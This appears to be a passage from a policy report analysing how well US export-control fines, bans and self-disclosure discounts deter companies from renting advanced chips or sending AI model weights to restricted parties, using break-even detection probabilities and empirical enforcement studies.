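A government can strengthen deterrence by raising either the chance of a fine or its size. A 1% chance of a $100 million fine has the same expected cost to the offender as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, but takes fewer investigators to enforce. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) describes a well-known result that, under certain circumstances, the best fine takes everything the offender owns, because the government can then save money by catching very few people. The note finds that the best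 fine is generally lower when some offenders are richer than others.

### A provider that rents out 1,000 chips

Suppose the cloud operator in the example chain rents the tenant 1,000 H100s for a year, without a licence, at $2.50 per chip per hour. The rent comes to 1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $21.9 million. If 30% of that is profit, the operator gains $6.6 million. The maximum fine, at twice the rent, is $43.8 million, so the break-even chance is 15%. If Congress raised the maximum to four times the transaction's value, the break-even chance would fall to 7.5%.

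Each break-even chance is the profit margin divided by the multiple used for the fine (30% ÷ 2 = 15%), so it does not depend on the size of the rental. A higher price changes it only if it changes the margin.

H100 rental prices rose quickly in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article using figures from Silicon Data, puts the hourly rent at just under $2 in January and close to $3 in August. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The table assumes that the operator's costs stay at $1.75 per chip per hour, based on a 30% margin at a price of $2.50.

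| Hourly price | Annual rent | Profit | Break-even chance, fine of twice the rent | Break-even chance, fine of four times the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $21.9 million | $6.6 million | 15% | 7.5% |
| $3.00 | $26.3 million | $11.0 million | 21% | 10% |
| $4.50 | $39.4 million | $24.1 million | 31% | 15% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high for a tenant that rents 1,000 chips for a year, since large customers usually pay less than the list price. Nebius's results suggest a margin of about 41% in the second quarter of 2026, before the price rise, though this excludes the cost of replacing worn-out chips.

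The gain also depends on what else the operator could do with the chips. If lawful customers would pay $4.50 an hour and the tenant offers $4.95, the operator gains 45 cents an hour by breaking the law. The maximum fine is $9.90 an hour, so the break-even chance is 4.5%. An operator with a half-empty data centre has already paid for its chips and would keep nearly all of the rent. If running them costs 10% of the rent, its break-even chance is 45%.

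A fine that deters operators in a boom may therefore be far too small in a slump. An operator with a queue of lawful customers has little reason to risk an unauthorised transfer. The market was booming in October 2026, when Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents for B200 chips had risen 120% since January.

### How likely is a fine?

Nobody seems to have estimated how often BIS catches companies that break export controls. The closest study, *Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017), examined all 143 cases that US authorities brought between 1978 and May 2013 against listed companies for bribing foreign officials. It used those companies' characteristics to estimate how many others had paid bribes without getting caught.

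A bribing company had an estimated 6.4% chance of facing enforcement. Even after allowing for expected penalties, the average project won with a bribe added 2.35% to the company's market value. To remove that profit, the authorities would have had to make penalties 8.3 times larger or catch 52.8% of offenders. Estimates of undetected crime are always uncertain, but bribery would have been profitable on average at any detection rate below 52.8%.

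If the chance of a fine is 6.4%, a fine of twice the rent has an expected cost of 12.8% of the rent, less than half of a 30% margin. A fine of four times the rent has an expected cost of 25.6%, still slightly below the margin. The chance of a fine may be higher for large rentals, because they produce monthly invoices and many employees know about them. It may also be lower, because the records are abroad and BIS has few investigators.

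BIS also rarely imposes the maximum. If the operator expected a penalty of half the transaction's value, which is what Bosch paid, the break-even chance at a 30% margin would be 60%.

### A developer that sends weights

Suppose an American developer sends model weights to a company on the Entity List without the required licence. It charges nothing, but expects the transfer to bring in $1 million of other business. If BIS treats the value of the transaction as zero, the maximum fine is $374,474. Even if the developer were certain to be fined that amount, it would still gain more than $600,000. If the chance of that fine were 6.4%, the expected fine would be about $24,000.

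The proposed increase to $1.2 million would lower the break-even chance to 83%, still far above any realistic detection rate. It would make no difference for a $5 million gain, which would exceed the fine even if the fine were certain.

If the developer instead sold the file for $50 million, BIS could fine it $100 million. Since copying a file costs almost nothing, nearly the whole price is profit, and the break-even chance is 50%, more than three times the figure for a cloud provider with a 30% margin. A fine linked to the price is therefore a weaker deterrent for weights than for compute, even when BIS can establish the price.

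Most closed developers want to keep their weights private anyway, so fines matter mainly to a developer that has already sold a copy or might send one to the wrong company by mistake.

### A shell company with nothing to lose

The tenant in the example chain may be a shell company that was set up to sign contracts and owns almost nothing. Suppose it has $100,000 in the bank and its Chinese parent expects to gain $5 million from the model. A $40 million fine can cost the tenant only $100,000, so even certain detection would not deter it.

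Lawyers call a party like this "judgment proof", meaning it can't pay the full amount a court or agency orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how such parties behave when they may cause accidents. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take part in harmful activities too often and take too little care when they do.

A ban does little better, because the parent can register a new company. The parent may have little left to lose if the United States has already stopped it from buying advanced chips.

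BIS therefore needs to hold someone else in the chain liable, most obviously the cloud operator. But some operators may also have little money of their own. In July 2026 Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed chips and the payments due from its customers, according to Asianet Newsable. If a smaller operator financed a single site this way and then failed, its lenders would normally have first claim on the chips, and BIS might collect very little.

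In that case, the server maker is the most useful target. It has assets, it wants to keep selling American chips, and it probably earns a small margin on each sale. With a 10% margin and a fine of twice the sale price, a 5% chance of being fined is enough to wipe out the expected profit. The November 2026 rule already puts pressure on suppliers by requiring them to find out how a data centre checks its customers. Lenders could add to the pressure, since a denial order would make the chips they hold as security harder to sell.

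Shavell also examines minimum asset requirements, which keep people out of a risky activity unless they could pay for the harm. A cloud operator could similarly ask for a deposit or a guarantee from the tenant's parent. If the parent expects to gain $5 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the deposit would have to be at least $25 million. That would deter most shell companies but also many honest start-ups.

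### Supplies, delays and salespeople

The basic model counts only the fine. For a cloud operator, losing access to new chips could cost more. Suppose a fined operator would also lose supplies worth $100 million in future profit. In the $2.50 example, the total penalty rises from $43.8 million to $143.8 million, and the break-even chance falls from 15% to 4.6%. This is below the detection rate that Karpoff and colleagues estimated for bribery, so the threat of losing supplies could deter an operator that a fine alone would not. The threat would have much less effect on an operator that did not plan to grow.

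Delay, by contrast, weakens the deterrent. If the operator pays the $43.8 million fine five years after the rental, and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine is equivalent to paying only $27.2 million at the time of the violation. The break-even chance rises to 24%.

*Can Trade Sanctions Be Enforced?* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Liu, 2025) describes a longer delay. Between 2008 and 2014, the Armenian business of the stock exchange company Nasdaq made 151 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions, worth $228 million. The US Treasury announced a fine of about $4 million in December 2023, nine years after the last apparent violation. By then the managers responsible could well have changed jobs.

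A company's managers and staff may also gain from a violation that is bad for the company. A salesperson with a 2% commission would earn $438,000 from the $21.9 million rental, while the shareholders would pay any fine. Personal penalties may deter them more than a fine on the company would. In the bribery cases, courts sent 31 individuals to prison for an average of 15.3 months, according to Karpoff and colleagues. BIS would need the Justice Department's help to threaten anyone with prison.

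Companies under investigation also have to pay lawyers, auditors and consultants. Carlson and Huneke, two compliance specialists writing in 2023, report that SAP spent $27 million fixing its export-control problems and that Siemens reportedly spent about $1 billion investigating bribery. Both sums were larger than the penalties. An operator that takes these costs into account will be more cautious than if it considered only the fine.

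### Does a fine damage a company's reputation?

Share prices can show whether investors expect a fine to hurt a company's future business. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied announcements by British financial regulators from 2001 to January 2011. The regulators then said nothing publicly about a case until it was over, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day.

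Beyond the fine itself, the companies lost on average nearly nine times as much in market value as they paid in fines. But they suffered this extra loss only when they had harmed their own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, such as people affected by money laundering, the share price did not react. In a VoxEU column, the researchers conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties in such cases.

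Most export-control violations belong in that group. A Malaysian bank that rents servers from the cloud operator suffers no direct harm when the operator also serves a Chinese-owned tenant. The bank may still leave if it fears that a ban will interrupt its service, so the damage to the operator's reputation would come mainly from the threat of losing supplies.

Berkowitz and colleagues used a similar method on 74 sanctions penalties that the Treasury imposed on listed financial companies between 2003 and 2023. They found no evidence of reputational loss across all 74, but did find some when the penalty was at or above the median and Americans had been searching online for the Treasury's sanctions office unusually often. In those cases, the loss was 6.2 times the penalty, measured from nine trading days before the announcement to nine after it.

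That result involves only 22 companies, and the penalties were small, averaging 0.002% of a company's market value. For a bank worth $100 billion, that would be $2 million. A further loss of 6.2 times that sum would be about $12 million, which is still minor for a bank of that size.

Berkowitz, Lezama and Liu found larger effects in earlier work on the same kind of penalty. After a large penalty, operating profit as a share of sales was about 7 percentage points lower for a year and 6 points lower for the next three years, relative to similar unpenalised companies. However, several of the largest penalties hit banks during or soon after the financial crisis, so it is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the banks' other troubles.

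Investors might react more strongly to a fine for renting chips to a Chinese developer, because the subject gets so much attention. Preble and Early argue in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations* that large, well-known companies have much more reputation at stake than smaller ones. A small Malaysian operator with no listed shares has little to fear from a stock market reaction.

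### Do companies change what they do?

Trade figures give more direct evidence of deterrence. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) examined US trade with sanctioned countries from 2003 to 2015 and found that it fell after the Treasury penalised companies for violations. This supports the view that enforcement changes behaviour, but the figures include lawful trade, so some of the fall may come from companies giving up business that the sanctions allowed.

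Studies of bribery enforcement raise the same difficulty. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter found in *Policeman for the World* that tougher American enforcement abroad reduced foreign investment in countries with a high risk of corruption. Companies from outside the United States cut their investment at least as much as American ones, which is encouraging for BIS because it also has to influence foreign companies. But the companies that found it hardest to maintain good internal controls invested less in those countries, which suggests that some stayed away because compliance was too expensive.

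Some companies offended again after being penalised. Of the 42 listed financial companies that Berkowitz and colleagues studied, the Treasury penalised 12 more than once, and HSBC and American Express six times each. This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because very large banks handle so many payments that they will make some mistakes however hard they try. That explanation would apply less to a cloud operator with a few dozen large tenants.

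None of these studies can show whether a higher chance of punishment works better than a larger fine, because that would require each to vary while the other stayed the same. The two are interchangeable in Becker's model, but a higher chance has practical advantages. A shell company can ignore a larger fine, while quicker detection could cut off its computing power before it finishes training.

### Are the penalties too low, or the rules too unclear?

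Officials at BIS believe past penalties were too small to influence companies. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that, before the Trump administration, too many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business – not a reason to change behavior". His enforcement chief, Peters, has asked Congress to consider higher maximum fines.

The previous administration had already said it had solved the same problem. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, said "word is out" that companies could no longer treat violations that way. Neither administration has offered much evidence of what companies think.

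The older export-control fines were certainly low compared with penalties for foreign bribery. Carlson and Huneke ranked the ten largest penalties of each kind up to April 2023, and the tenth-largest for bribery was 406 times the tenth-largest for export-control violations. Yet the study by Karpoff and colleagues suggests that bribery was usually profitable even with those larger penalties.

The opposing view is that companies are already too cautious because they do not know exactly what the law forbids, a problem lawyers call over-compliance. Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, link American penalties to a fall in other countries' trade with sanctioned states, including trade that American law may not prohibit.

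Compliance spending also suggests that companies worry about more than the fines. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that the average American financial company spent $11.1 million on sanctions and related compliance in 2022, while the average Treasury sanctions penalty on a financial company was $3.3 million. The comparison is rough, because the spending also covers rules against money laundering, and most companies paid no penalty.

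The November 2026 rule leaves much unclear. BIS's claim that some rentals were already unlawful will probably surprise many companies, according to National Law Review. CSIS reports that government-led training for exporters has also slowed while penalties have risen.

Suppose an honest operator gets an application from the Singapore start-up whose largest shareholder is a Chinese fund with a 30% stake. The operator thinks there is a 20% chance that renting it 1,000 chips would be unlawful. It keeps full records and would answer any question from BIS, so it expects to pay the fine if the rental turns out to be unlawful. With a 30% margin and a fine of twice the rent, it should refuse any customer when the chance of a violation is above 15%. It therefore turns the start-up away, although the rental is probably lawful.

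A dishonest operator that hides its records would accept the same customer if it thought BIS had only a 6.4% chance of finding out. Raising the maximum fine to four times the rent would not quite deter it, but would lead the honest operator to refuse any customer with more than a 7.5% chance of being unlawful. Better detection would help deter the dishonest operator without making the honest one more cautious. Clearer rules would help the honest operator and make it easier to prove that the dishonest one had broken them.

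This is a good argument for spending on investigators and guidance before raising fines for rentals. It is less persuasive for free transfers of weights, where the current maximum fine is so low that it barely deters anyone.

### What fines, bans and discounts do best

Fines work best against a company that has assets US authorities can reach and sells something with a clear price. If BIS bases the fine on rent, the maximum grows with every day of an unlawful rental, which gives an operator that discovers who its tenant is a reason to close the account at once. If BIS bases the fine on the value of the chips, the maximum stays the same however long the rental lasts, so an operator that has already broken the rules might keep collecting the rent.

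Bans are better suited than fines to foreign companies that BIS cannot force to pay, provided those companies still need American supplies. Bans also work partly by incapacitation, a subject covered in *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008). Incapacitation makes it harder for an offender to repeat the offence, whether or not the threat of punishment deters it. A company that cannot get new chips cannot rent them to anyone, though it may keep renting out the ones it has.

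Penalty discounts for self-disclosure help most with mistakes that a company discovers later. CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019) treats disclosure as a second way to promote compliance, alongside the fear of punishment. Disclosure can alert BIS to cases that its investigators would never find.

The discount alone gives a company little reason to come forward. Suppose an operator discovers that it has made an honest mistake involving $20 million in rent. The base amount of its fine is up to $10 million if it discloses the violation, and up to $20 million if it stays silent and BIS finds out. On those figures, disclosure lowers the expected fine only if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

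BIS treats deliberate silence as an aggravating factor, which gives the operator more reason to disclose. If silence led BIS to classify the case as egregious, the base amount could reach $40 million, and the operator would do better to disclose if the chance of discovery is above 25%. It may also disclose in the hope of receiving a warning letter instead of a fine, or to avoid criminal charges.

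Axelrod said that BIS received nearly 70% more significant disclosures in the 18 months after it announced a tougher disclosure policy than in the 18 months before. He credited that policy and the agency's higher profile. Companies may also have had more violations to report, because the United States was adding many new controls on Russia and China in those years.

An operator that knowingly rents to a front company will probably report itself only if it expects someone else to do so first.

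### Once the weights have left

No fine or ban can bring back weights that a developer has sent or a tenant has downloaded. A penalty can still warn other developers, and it may stop the first one from sending improved versions. This could matter quite a lot in a field where new models quickly overtake old ones, because the recipient would have to do its own work to keep up.

The government also benefits from knowing that a transfer has happened. If the model is good at hacking, for example, officials can warn the organisations most at risk. A developer that sent the file by mistake should therefore report it within days, but the discount saves it at most $187,237 under the present maximum. BIS could offer to waive the fine for prompt reports of accidental transfers. This would reduce deterrence only very slightly, because the fine is already so small.

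Small fines also give developers little reason to invest in prevention. Suppose better safeguards would cost $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of an accidental, unlicensed transfer from 5% to 1%. If BIS imposed the maximum fine every time, the safeguards would save the developer an average of about $15,000 a year in fines. If a transfer would do $1 billion of damage to national security, the safeguards would prevent an average of $40 million of damage a year.

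A developer's own interests partly fill this gap. If losing control of the weights would cost it $200 million in sales, the safeguards would save it an average of $8 million a year and would be well worth buying. But a developer about to replace a model may not expect to lose many sales, even if someone could still use the old model to do serious harm.

For weights, then, BIS would do better to require precautions than to rely on fines after a transfer. It could require developers to have two people approve any copy that leaves the company, limit how fast data can leave their servers, and keep decryption keys from anyone who does not need them. The abandoned 2025 rule included some requirements of this kind for data centres. BIS could then penalise a developer for skipping a precaution while the weights were still under the developer's control.

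BIS has few opportunities to impose such conditions on model developers now, because most can send their weights abroad without applying for a licence. It has more opportunities with compute, because large rentals to companies from restricted countries need a licence. A licence could require the operator to check the tenant's ownership before training starts and again every month, and to suspend the account if the tenant stops answering questions.
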